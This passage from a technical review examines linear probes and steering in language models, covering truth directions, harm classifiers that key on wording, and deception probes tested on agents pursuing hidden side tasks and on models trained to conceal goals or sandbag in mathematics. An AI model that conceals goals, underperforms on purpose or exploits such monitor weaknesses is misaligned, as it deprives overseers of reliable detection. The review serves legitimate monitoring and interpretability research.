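This conclusion depends on what counts as a general direction. Suppose truth varies only along the first dimension in one domain and only along the second in another. The probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) then score at chance on each other's domain, but (1, 1) separates true from false in both. A probe trained on both domains can therefore succeed by adding unrelated directions. Ying and colleagues define truth directions by what a probe can read, so they would count (1, 1) as general. They suggest that their own general directions may be such sums. Transfer between the five types of truth is better evidence of a shared direction, because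 those probes had no training data from the type they were tested on.

The team also looked for directions that do not generalize. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another probe, and repeated this several times. After they also removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, most of the remaining directions classified their own domain well and the others at close to chance. In a separate test, they erased the information that predicts one type of truth. Probes for the other types still worked on their own domains, but they transferred to only some of the domains they had transferred to before. Different domains therefore seem to share different directions.

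Finally, they steered Llama-3.1-8B along these directions at layer 15 while it answered factual questions, and measured the log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to a wrong answer's. Domain-specific directions raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, making the ratio about 5% larger, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The best direction for detecting lies in many domains was therefore not the best for improving factual answers. However, the effects are small, and the test favours directions learned from facts. A direction specific to sycophancy lowered the ratio even more than the general direction.

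### Nearly perpendicular probes that agree

Ying and colleagues compared the probes' directions to explain which probes transfer. Ordinary cosine similarity was close to zero for most pairs, including the definitional and empirical probes, even though the definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. Across all pairs of datasets, ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variance in transfer, while Mahalanobis cosine similarity explained 98%.

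For two probe directions u and w, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity is

MCS(u, w) = uᵀTw / (√(uᵀTu) √(wᵀTw))

where T is the total covariance of the texts in the new domain. (Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of a covariance matrix, because it compares texts rather than probes.) The MCS is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same texts.

Ordinary cosine and MCS can differ widely. Suppose hidden states have three dimensions that vary independently, with variances of 100, 0.01 and 0.01. The probes (1, 10, 0) and (1, 0, 10) have an ordinary cosine of 0.01, so they are almost perpendicular. But the dimensions on which they differ hardly vary, so nearly all the variation in both probes' scores comes from the first dimension. Their MCS is 0.99, and they rank texts in almost the same order.

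The reverse can happen too. With variances of 0.0001, 1 and 1, the probes (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.99 but an MCS of only 0.01.

A researcher could therefore take the near-zero cosines between these probes as evidence that the model has a separate notion of truth for each domain, or take the same probes' high MCS values as evidence that the domains share one. MCS is the relevant measure for judging whether a probe will work in another domain. According to Ying and colleagues, their data effectively vary along fewer than 200 directions in a space of 8,192 dimensions, so ordinary cosine mostly compares weights that barely affect any score.

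MCS doesn't show that the model uses a shared direction. It also depends on the texts, so two probes can give similar results on empirical facts but different results on sycophantic answers. The same caution applies to the harmfulness and refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues compared in Llama 2. These directions have a cosine of about 0.1, but they could still rank ordinary requests in nearly the same order. The steering experiments are better evidence that they differ.

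### Why the similarity tracks transfer

In June 2026, Ying and colleagues published a proof that explains the close fit. The proof compares any probe w with the new domain's Fisher discriminant, w* = Σ⁻¹δ. As before, δ is the mean difference, Σ is the within-class covariance and D is the Mahalanobis distance between the classes, all measured in the new domain. The classes are the same size, so the total covariance is T = Σ + ¼δδᵀ.

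1. Scale w so that wᵀΣw = 1. This doesn't change how w ranks the texts, and its signal-to-noise ratio becomes s = w · δ.
2. Since Σw* = δ and δ · w* = D², the numerator of the MCS is wᵀTw* = s + ¼sD² = s(1 + D²/4).
3. In the denominator, wᵀTw = 1 + s²/4 and w*ᵀTw* = D²(1 + D²/4).
4. Dividing gives MCS = (s/D) √((1 + D²/4) / (1 + s²/4)). When D is large, this is close to s/√(4 + s²).
5. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, the AUROC of w is Φ(s/√2).

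Both quantities therefore depend on s. They rise steeply at first and then flatten, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. These are the values for large D, with the straight line that has the curve's slope at the centre:

| Signal-to-noise ratio s | MCS | AUROC | Straight line, 0.5 + 0.564 × MCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
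| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

The line has to fail near the top, because AUROC can't exceed 1.

Ying and colleagues then tested the relationship at more layers, in two more models and on other concepts, including author gender and the gender of people in texts. The tests also covered a mixture of standard language tasks, such as classifying reviews by sentiment.

| Condition | Variance in transfer explained by MCS | By ordinary cosine |
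|---|---|---|
| Truth, Llama-3.3-70B, layer 20 | 99% | 63% |
| Truth, Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33 | 98% | 44% |
| Truth, Llama-3.3-70B, layer 50 | 96% | 42% |
| Truth, Llama-3.3-70B, layer 65 | 98% | 45% |
| Truth, Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 53% |
| Truth, Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 66% |
| Gender, Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 72% |
| Language tasks, Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 6% |

The relationship holds at every layer tested, so a good fit at one layer is not a reason to conclude that truth is located there. The transfer itself can differ between layers.

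The proof also predicts when the straight line should break down:

- If the within-class covariance replaces the total covariance, MCS becomes s/D and no longer flattens. The variance explained on the truth data falls from 98% to 83%.
- If D is small, each domain has its own slope, so a single line fits them poorly. In simulations with D between 0.1 and 2, it explained 67%.
- If one class is much larger than the other, the slope becomes steeper. In simulations with varying imbalance, a single line explained 84%.
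- If the reference is a mean-difference probe instead of the Fisher discriminant, the variance explained on the truth data falls to 79%.

The last failure matters most for localization claims because so many of them use mean differences. It occurs in the earlier example, where the mean difference is (6, 1) and the variances are 36 and 0.04. With the mean difference as the reference, the poor probe (1, 0) has an MCS of almost 1 but an AUROC of only 0.76, while the Fisher discriminant has an MCS of 0.49 and an AUROC above 0.999. The poor probe agrees with the reference mainly because both pick up the same irrelevant variation.

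Ying and colleagues say that small distances don't affect their language-model data, because D was above 20 in every domain. But the shortage of training texts probably inflates those distances, as noted earlier. A held-out AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of only about 2.3. The explanation for the observed fit depends on their argument, although the fit itself does not.

Computing MCS requires labelled texts from the new domain to train the reference probe, which is its main practical limit. Anyone who has those labels can measure the old probe's AUROC directly. MCS therefore explains why a probe transferred or failed, but it can't predict that a monitor will miss a kind of lie nobody has labelled yet. Ying and colleagues suggest that a reference probe trained without labels might remove this limit.

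### Harmful wording without harm

Poor transfer can also mean that the probe never detected the intended concept. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the last token's hidden state to separate malicious from benign prompts. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the training datasets. They then took classifiers trained on one malicious dataset, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on prompts from other malicious datasets. The Llama-3.1-8B classifier trained on BeaverTailsEval detected only 29% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench.

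A shift in scores that left the threshold in the wrong place cannot alone explain all of these results. With only such a shift, the classifiers should still flag a higher share of malicious prompts than benign ones, but some did not. The classifier for Gemma-3-27B trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged none of the HarmBench prompts but 10% of harmless instructions from another dataset, Dolly.

Wang and colleagues found three signs that the classifiers relied on wording:

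- A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences and uses no language model, usually reached more than 95% accuracy on the same datasets.
- GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts with harmless words but kept the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts as benign. After GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.
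- On harmless questions with alarming words, the classifiers raised false alarms in 40% to 80% of cases.

Even simple cues can produce high scores. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) reports that a harmful-input probe on a Mistral model had an AUROC just 2.5 percentage points higher than that of a baseline that used only prompt length.

The training data are a more likely cause of the failure than probing itself, which Wang and colleagues blame because other types of classifier failed in the same way. Few of the benign examples had the format of the malicious ones, so format was a reliable cue for any classifier trained on them. The models classified at least 96% of the original prompts correctly when asked directly, so they can make the distinction.

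More varied training data seem to help. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tests probes on datasets left out of training and compares each dataset's malicious prompts with a shared pool of benign ones. In Llama, the AUROC was 0.81 for HarmBench and 0.98 for AdvBench. Wang and colleagues' classifiers did badly on both benchmarks. Adding a question about intent before reading the hidden state raised the HarmBench result to 0.91, so how well a probe can detect harmfulness at a given layer depends partly on what the model has just been asked.

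### Hard negatives and later layers

If the examples in a contrast set also differ in wording, a layer profile may show where the network processes wording rather than the concept. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) demonstrates this with a control that applies two harm probes, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer, to two collections of harmless texts. A probe that detects only harm should score 0.5 on this test.

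| | Early-layer probe | Middle-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, harmful against benign prompts | 0.643 | 0.933 |
| AUROC, one harmless collection against another | 0.866 | 0.792 |

The early-layer probe is better at telling the harmless collections apart than at detecting harm, so it mostly detects topic. The middle-layer probe does detect harm, but its score of 0.792 on harmless texts shows that topic influences it too.

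Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, changed the examples instead. Their easy contrast set pairs AdvBench requests with ordinary instructions, and prompt length alone separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.688. The hard set comes from XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts were written to resemble each other, and length alone gives an AUROC of only 0.534. Balani and Panda trained probes on the English prompts at every layer and chose the layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC. In Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers), the best layer moved from 13 with easy negatives to 23 with hard ones. In Aya Expanse 8B (32 layers), it moved from 3 to 20.

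Balani and Panda suggest that recognizing a concept takes more computation than recognizing a surface cue. This is plausible, but the exact layers are uncertain. The best English AUROC was 1.000 on the easy set and at least 0.997 on the hard set in both models, so several layers probably tied for best.

Ties can also affect a probe's direction. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), with 100 examples per class, every setting of regularization (how strongly training penalizes large weights) reached a cross-validated AUROC of about 1. Choosing the first of the tied settings gives a probe that points almost exactly along the mean difference. In a comparison with 2,000 training examples, a learned direction did better than the mean difference, with an AUROC of 0.806 against 0.741. Sim and Park found the opposite on their hardest benchmarks, where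 distance to the class averages did slightly better than a trained probe, so neither measure is reliably more robust to new data.

Wang and colleagues' comparison of layers gives some support to later locations. These are the accuracies of classifiers trained with BeaverTailsEval:

| Model | Layer | New prompts from the training datasets | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | first | 94% | 24% |
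| | middle | 100% | 38% |
| | last | 100% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | first | 98% | 23% |
| | middle | 100% | 32% |
| | last | 100% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | first | 97% | 33% |
| | middle | 100% | 46% |
| | last | 100% | 43% |

The first layer transferred worst in all three models. The middle and last layers performed similarly on the familiar data but differently on AdvBench. Even so, every layer missed more than half of the malicious prompts, so choosing a better layer did not make up for a poor contrast set.

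Hard negatives also changed the conclusion about how well English probes work in other languages. Balani and Panda applied their English probes to translations into nine languages. With easy negatives, the Qwen probe had an AUROC of at least 0.977 in every language, which suggests that the representation of harmfulness survives translation. With hard negatives, the average for high-resource languages such as French and Spanish fell by only 0.017, but the average for Telugu, Swahili and Amharic fell by 0.276. In Amharic the AUROC was 0.561, close to chance. Poor translation does not fully explain the drop, because Telugu and Vietnamese had similar translation scores, but the AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese.

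Probes can fail on hard examples even in English. According to Balani and Panda, Schwarz (2026) found that a mean-difference probe's AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on unrelated sources to between 0.590 and 0.690 on harmful and benign prompts with matching topics and wording. Balani and Panda's own English probes did far better on XSTest, perhaps because they were trained on hard examples or used learned weights instead of the mean difference.

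### Deception in realistic scenarios

For deception probes, the choice of contrasting prompts can matter much more than the choice of layer. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B. Each training pair had the same factual statement as the model's reply, but one system prompt called for honesty and the other for deception. The researchers varied the prompt wording, facts, tokens and layer, then tested the probes on the model's own answers in other scenarios. The pair of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and the layer explained 2.7%. In Llama-3.3-70B the shares were 71.0% and 5.8%.

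These figures show that a researcher who compares only layers may miss the larger source of variation. They don't show that layers never matter. For Gemma, the team tested only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, so the results would not reveal poor performance in early layers.

With a standard pair of prompts, the probe at layer 20 had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten deception datasets, with 0.984 on one and 0.374 on another. It also flagged harmless fiction as deceptive. Choosing the best pair of prompts for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but that choice used the test results. The probe selected on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half in only 45% of cases.

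Probes trained on examples from the test dataset itself reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. All of these results come from layer 20, so the failures show only that the standard probe pointed in the wrong direction for some datasets, not that the layer lacks information about deception.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) show how much probes can improve with broader training. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples, labelled by whether the model stated something that the conversation had shown to be false. The two classes are the same size, and the researchers controlled for length and number of messages. They then tested probes on AI agents carrying out a legitimate task, some of which had also been told to complete a hidden one. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask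 you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No".

The best probes detected hidden actions with an AUROC of 98.7% in the SHADE-Arena environments and 98.0% in the BashArena environments. The strongest monitors that read only the agent's visible actions reached 97.7% and 97.6%, respectively. On SHADE-Arena, performance was still improving at the largest amount of training data.

In some tests, the answer could not be read from the text alone. The researchers asked models trained to conceal a goal whether they had it, and compared their false denials with true denials of other goals. The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight models, just above 80% for two others, and 63% for a model trained to underperform in mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues present evidence that this last model may not represent itself as having the goal until it has seen an example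 of the behaviour.

These results are strong evidence that hidden states contain usable information about deception, but much weaker evidence about where that information is, because each probe combined six layers spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. On the largest model, Kimi K3, probes that processed many layers and tokens together reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for averaged linear probes that each read one layer and token. A monitor doesn't need to read from a single location, and restricting it to one may make it worse at detecting deception.

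### Frozen and refitted probes

A fall in a probe's score after a change in prompt or training may not mean that the model's representation has changed. The fall can be measured with a frozen probe, which keeps the weights it learned before the change, or with a refitted probe, which learns new weights afterwards.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, tested probes in a simple game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the bit and a rival the opposite. With an ally, the truth and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish them. With a rival, they are always opposite, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for the truth would have an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer. Long and colleagues' probes for models instructed to lie have the same ambiguity.

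It can also create a false location. In a Gemma-2-9B model trained to deceive rivals, the truth score of a probe trained on allies began to fall in the middle layers and reached 0.006 at the last layer. A reader of that layer profile might conclude that the model suppresses the truth halfway through. But probes trained on labelled conversations with both allies and rivals reached 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there. (They also had about twice as many training examples.)

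The prompt states the bit, so a probe that reads the truth at layer 4 may only be reading a copy of the prompt. When a Gemma-2-9B model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. As with hard negatives, the information became readable only in later layers once the easy cue was removed.

Jayabahu then tested Llama-3.1-8B with 14 variants of the system prompt, without changing the model's weights. Probes refitted on allies for each variant had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rivals. A single frozen probe from a reference prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same variants. In the most extreme variant, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986, although both were perfect on new conversations with that variant's allies. The low score therefore came from the refitted probe's direction, and the truth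 was still readable along the frozen probe's direction.

A frozen probe can fail even when the information it was trained to detect is still available. When Jayabahu applied a probe trained on the version with a stated bit to the version where the model had to infer the bit, its AUROC fell to 0.282 in one model. Refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24, so the information was available in another direction. He therefore advises researchers to report the scores of both a single frozen direction across all conditions and the refitted probes before they attribute a difference to the representation. He also recommends including labelled examples of deception in the training data where they exist.

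This advice also applies to the Truthfulness Spectrum study's comparison of models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat assistant. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other kinds of falsehood. But they trained separate probes for each version, so the learned directions could differ for other reasons, and in two Qwen models the effect appeared only with stronger regularization. Testing the base model's probes unchanged on the chat model would help show whether the representation moved or only the probes did.

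## Interventions on layers and token positions

The layer where a probe reads a concept best can be a long way from the layer where an intervention works best.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) was an early demonstration that high probe accuracy for a property does not mean the model uses that property to predict words. The method erases a property such as part of speech from BERT's hidden states, passes the altered states to the layer that predicts words, and measures how much the predictions change. If the model relies on the property, its predictions should get worse. The study also used erasure to re-examine an earlier claim that BERT's layers follow the steps of a traditional language-processing pipeline.

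A property can be readable from the hidden states even if the network doesn't use it, because the hidden states alone don't determine the property's causal effect, as in the three-layer example. Later studies measured both readability and the effect of an intervention at every layer, so the two can be compared directly.

### Reading through the model's own output matrix

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) looked for a measure that would identify the best steering layer without trial interventions. The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, whose 26 layers Billa numbers from 0 to 25, and five families of prompts with one-token answers, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," followed by "Thursday". For each family, Billa picked one target answer and computed the mean difference between prompts with that answer and all other prompts. Adding this vector to the other prompts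 at one layer should raise the probability of the target answer. The steering effect is the size of that rise.

The proposed measure is based on the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the hidden state of an earlier layer. Normally, this matrix only turns the last hidden state into token scores. Billa counts how often the correct answer then gets the highest score, which requires no training. This output-matrix accuracy is the main part of Billa's Linear Accessibility Profile, which also records how much more a small neural network can decode at each layer and how strongly the rest of the model amplifies a small random change.

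A trained linear probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer for all five families, but steering at early layers had no effect. Output-matrix accuracy was zero up to layer 15 and rose steeply between layers 18 and 24. Its rank correlation with the steering effect across layers was between 0.72 and 0.87, depending on the family.

The table shows how much the target's probability rose at the layer each method selected, with the final layer excluded for the output-matrix method. Billa left out the trained probe for two families because they had fewer than ten prompts with the target answer.

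| Family (target answer) | Prompts with target | Best layer | Output matrix | Always layer 24 | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences ("November") | 10 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes ("thin") | 4 | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
| Analogies ("dark") | 3 | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic ("9") | 74 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography ("Spanish") | 56 | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

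The output matrix has an advantage over any probe because it is part of the model. The effect of a small change v is g · v, where the sensitivity g depends on the later layers. After the last layer, if we ignore normalization, the score of token t is uₜ · h, where uₜ is that token's row of the output matrix, so g is simply uₜ. A vector added at an earlier layer stays in the residual stream, which gives

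effect on the score of t = uₜ · v + changes that v causes in later layers

The output matrix is enough to compute the first term. The second term tends to matter less towards the end of the network, where few layers remain.

A method that reads hidden states more accurately can be worse for choosing which layer to steer. Billa also tried the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer before applying the output matrix. At layer 22, it raised accuracy for geography from 0.26 to 0.70. But it identified the best layer to steer only for geography. Its chosen layers gave 8% of the best steering effect for analogies, 47% for sequences and a slightly negative effect for arithmetic.

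### How much of the result is depth?

The trained probe did worse than the other methods, but it failed less generally than the paper's text suggests. In arithmetic, the layer the probe picked gave 87% of the best effect. The probe was nearly useless only for sequences, where its accuracy is hard to interpret. If its task was to separate the target prompts from the rest, as seems likely, a classifier that always answered "not November" would be right for 423 of 433 prompts, or 98%. AUROC would have been a better test of whether early layers hold the information.

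The simple rule "steer at layer 24" also did nearly as well as the output matrix. Both the steering effect and the output-matrix accuracy increase with depth, so they would correlate even if the accuracy gave no layer-specific information. When Billa controlled for layer number, a correlation of 0.51 remained across all families, but for geography it was 0.37 and no longer statistically significant. This control is incomplete because it removes only a linear trend, while both quantities stay near zero for most of the network and then jump.

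The amplification of random changes is another reason for doubt. It contains no information about the target answer, but over all families it correlated with the steering effect nearly as strongly as the output-matrix accuracy did (−0.71 compared with 0.78). It was the stronger predictor in three of the five families, and in arithmetic its correlation reached −0.99.

Geography is also the one case where the recommended layer failed. With all layers allowed, the output-matrix accuracy peaked at 0.28 at the final layer, layer 25. Steering there had 0.1% of the effect of steering at layer 22, where the accuracy was 0.26. Geography's perfect score in the table depends on excluding the final layer, which Billa justifies by its anomalous readings. The exclusion is reasonable, but without it, a 0.02 difference in accuracy leads to choosing a layer where steering has almost no effect.

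Billa then used 24 pairs of answers, such as Europe and Asia, to test which concepts can be steered at all. In five models, a concept's highest output-matrix accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. Part of this correlation comes from concepts where both values are near zero. Among concepts with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models and at least 0.84 in the other three.

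The length of the added vector may also matter. It was 2.4 for the pair natural and artificial, and 112.5 for Europe and Asia. Across the ten concepts in Gemma for which Billa lists lengths, the steering effect has a rank correlation of 0.68 with vector length and 0.55 with output-matrix accuracy. Ten concepts are too few to show which is the better predictor, but a concept may seem impossible to steer partly because the added vector was very short.

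All these tasks have one-token answers, so the same output matrix makes the prediction and produces the result. Honesty and harmfulness have no such token. Billa comes closest to testing such a concept in a small experiment on refusal in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts. The reading measure was how well the refusal direction separated the two groups, and its correlation with the steering effect was 0.945 over eight layers. An ordinary separation measure can therefore track steering quite well, although both again increased with depth, and steering had no useful effect in the first three layers, where separation was already 65% to 88%.

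### Speech models and very small effects

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, made the comparison in three speech recognition models, which make more mistakes for some groups of speakers than for others. They trained probes for the speaker's sex, age and accent at 25 points in each model. Then, for recordings from a group with more errors, they added a vector pointing towards a group with fewer. They measured the benefit as the fall in word error rate, roughly the share of words the model gets wrong.

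In Whisper, the correlation between a layer's probe accuracy for sex and its steering benefit was 0.004. The probe was best at layer 9 and steering at layer 23. In HuBERT, the same comparison for age gave a correlation of 0.64, and the best layers were 13 and 12. (Whisper's result used the mean difference. With the probe's own direction, the correlation was −0.29.)

The zero correlation in Whisper is weaker evidence of a dissociation than it looks. Before steering, the error rates for men and women differed by only 0.76 percentage points, and the clearest improvements from steering were about 0.2 points. Differences between layers in such small benefits are mostly noise, particularly since each layer's benefit was the best over several steering strengths. For age in HuBERT, the initial gap was 9.9 points, which left more room for real differences between layers. In 22 follow-up runs across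 all the models, Bourrel and colleagues found nine improvements whose 95% interval excluded zero, all smaller than 0.7 points.

The best layer for detecting age also depended on which ages the probe had to distinguish. In HuBERT, it was layer 8 for five age groups, but layer 13 when the probe had to distinguish only teenagers from people in their forties.

Even when steering moved the hidden states as intended, recognition barely changed. In one Whisper run, the share of recordings that a probe at the next layer assigned to the target group rose from 6% to nearly 100%, and it was still 97% at the end of the encoder, the part of the model that processes the sound. The error rate fell by only 0.24 points. In a Wav2Vec2 run, the share rose from 8% to nearly 100%, but later layers largely undid the shift and the error rate rose slightly. The largest improvement came from a run in which fewer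 than half of the recordings changed group. A layer profile of probe flips, the measure Li and Subramani used for steering, would have ranked these runs in mostly the wrong order.

### A perfect probe at all 32 layers

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* reports a case where the intervention results have a clear peak and the probe results have none. The study tests whether models trained on images and text use image-related representations for spatial problems stated in words. In Chameleon-7B, the researchers computed the mean difference between text-token and image-token vectors, then ablated this direction one layer at a time while the model solved text problems.

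Ablation at layer 5 lowered accuracy on navigation problems by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on logical expressions by 5.6. Navigation accuracy fell by about 21 points with ablation at layers 6 and 7, and by no more than 6 at layers 0 to 4. Ablation at layer 20 made no difference. A linear probe distinguished the two kinds of problem with an accuracy of 1.000 at all 32 layers. The researchers attribute this partly to vocabulary, because navigation problems contain words like "left" and logical expressions contain words like "True".

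The peak at layer 5 is clear, but it is less clear what it locates. The navigation problems ask whether a series of moves leads back to the start, so guessing yes or no would be right about half the time. The ablation lowered accuracy from 42% to about 14%. Losing spatial information should move accuracy towards 50%, not far below it, so the ablation must also have led to unusable or systematically wrong answers.

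Restricting the probe to the ablated direction made its profile only slightly more informative. Accuracy averaged 94% over layers 0 to 6 and 98% over layers 7 to 15, and it was perfect at layer 5. Probes restricted to random directions were nearly as accurate in the early layers.

To remove the vocabulary cue, the researchers also trained probes on navigation problems alone, in ten model configurations. A direction probe predicted whether the final position was ahead of or behind the start, and a distance probe predicted whether it was far from the start. In eight configurations, the direction probe worked best at layer 0 and the distance probe worked best in late layers. Layer 0 is too early for a model to have worked through a series of moves, so the direction probe probably relied on words such as "forward".

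In two other models, the best direction for reading worked poorly for intervening, or the reverse. BAGEL has separate pathways for understanding and generating images. In its understanding pathway, a probe along the text–image direction reached 73% accuracy at layer 27, clearly above random directions, but ablating the direction in layers 21 to 27 did not selectively impair performance on spatial problems. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the corresponding direction at layer 8 distinguished the two kinds of problem with only 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 83%. But ablating it at that layer alone lowered accuracy on problems about coloured objects by 75.7 points and left performance on a control task intact.

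The type of intervention mattered just as much in Qwen3-VL-8B. Amplifying the same direction at layer 8, or adding it to every hidden state, changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. A steering profile would therefore have shown little effect at layer 8, where ablation had a large one. The researchers suggest that the model already uses the signal fully, so strengthening it does not help.

A null result can also come from the way the direction was computed. In Chameleon-30B, ablating the text–image direction had no selective effect in 19 combinations of layers and ablation strengths. That result alone would have supported the claim that the larger model had no location where ablation had a selective effect. But when the researchers recomputed the direction from real images processed by the model itself, ablating it in layers 12 to 23 lowered navigation accuracy by 33.6 points and left accuracy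 on logical expressions almost unchanged.

### The layer where a probe's score rises fastest

When a probe is accurate at every layer, its peak accuracy does not help identify which layer to analyse. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the steepest-rise rule to the average probe score of positive examples. Palit, Draye and colleagues call the resulting layer the belief point and analyse how a model forms a concept at that layer.

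In Gemma-2-2B, the rule puts toxicity at layer 22 and truthfulness at layer 14. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, it puts toxicity at layer 14 and truthfulness at layer 1. Toxicity is late in both models, but truthfulness is in the middle of Gemma-2-2B and almost at the start of Llama-3.2-1B.

The score grows with the norm of the hidden state, so an increase in the norm alone could produce the steepest rise. That rise is also not necessarily where the model first picks up the concept. For toxicity in Gemma, two first-layer features that respond to slurs and insults about intelligence carried much of the information about the final probe score.

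Palit and colleagues removed features at the belief point but did not test whether steering works best there. At layer 22 of Gemma, removing the features that supported only the toxicity score reduced that score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Removing those that supported only the next token changed that token every time and hardly affected the score. In Llama, where the rule had put truthfulness at layer 1, removing the features specific to the probe changed neither the score nor the next token.

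The point of steepest rise is a plausible place to study how a probe gets its signal, but these results don't show that it is a good place to intervene to change what the model writes. They also don't rule out effects later in the answer, because they cover only the next token.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different token positions

Zhao and colleagues claim that chat models represent harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and refusal at the last token of the prompt. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) treat this finding as causal evidence that a model can register harm without refusing, and they build their analysis on it.

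The steering experiments with two directions support the claim that the concepts are separate. They don't show that the concepts sit at separate positions, because a model could carry both directions at both positions. The evidence for separate positions comes from the distances to clusters.

Probe results suggest that harmfulness is readable at both positions. Ifebi and colleagues trained probes on the last token of the prompt, which is Zhao and colleagues' refusal position. For most of the 18 languages they tested, the probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.85 from early layers onwards. These languages included Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, in which the models refused harmful requests much less reliably than in English. The harmless requests were made by replacing the harmful phrases in the originals, so the probes may have relied on individual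 words. The probes' success is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' clusters, because the hidden state of a harmful request can lie nearer to the "accepted" cluster overall and still differ from those of harmless requests in a direction that a probe can find.

An intervention at a token position also has to specify a layer. After the last layer, only the final position affects the next token, so changing the hidden state at an earlier position, such as the last instruction token, has no effect on the next token, even if a probe can decode harmfulness there perfectly. A change at an earlier layer can affect the next token because later positions may attend to it. Information can remain decodable at a position many layers after the model last uses it.

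Activation patching at every layer and token position could test the claim that harmfulness moves from the instruction to the end of the prompt. If it does, replacing the hidden state at the last instruction token should affect refusal in early layers and lose its effect in later ones. Replacing the hidden state at the last prompt token should have a growing effect over the same layers.

### Choosing a refusal layer by cosine or by behaviour

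For refusal, we can compare the layers that two methods select from the same candidates. The candidates are the mean differences between harmful and harmless requests at every layer and each of the last five prompt tokens. Arditi and colleagues test each candidate by its effect on the output, using words typical of refusals. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tests each by its effect on hidden states. It uses cosine similarity to measure how closely harmless requests resemble harmful ones when shifted along the direction, and how closely harmful requests resemble harmless ones after the opposite change.

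The table gives the chosen layers, with the token position in brackets, counted back from the end of the prompt. The last column also uses the cosine method, but for a different intervention. That intervention acts at a single layer and uses the average harmless request as its baseline.

| Model | By behaviour | By cosine | By cosine, other intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25 (−5) | 25 (−5) | 32 (−1) |
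| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 (−5) | 10 (−5) | 14 (−2) |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 (−5) | 11 (−1) | 12 (−1) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50 (−3) | 49 (−3) | 57 (−1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15 (−1) | 15 (−1) | 19 (−4) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 (−1) | 23 (−2) | 24 (−2) |
| Gemma-7B | 14 (−1) | 14 (−4) | 18 (−1) |
| Gemma-2-27B | none | 0 (−4) | 21 (−2) |

Both methods returned a result for seven models. They selected the same layer in four of these models and adjacent layers in the other three. They selected the same token position in four models, but matched on both layer and position in only two. The choice of token at the end of the prompt therefore seems much less certain than the choice of layer. None of the candidates came from the instruction itself, so these results cannot test the token position that Zhao and colleagues identified for harmfulness.

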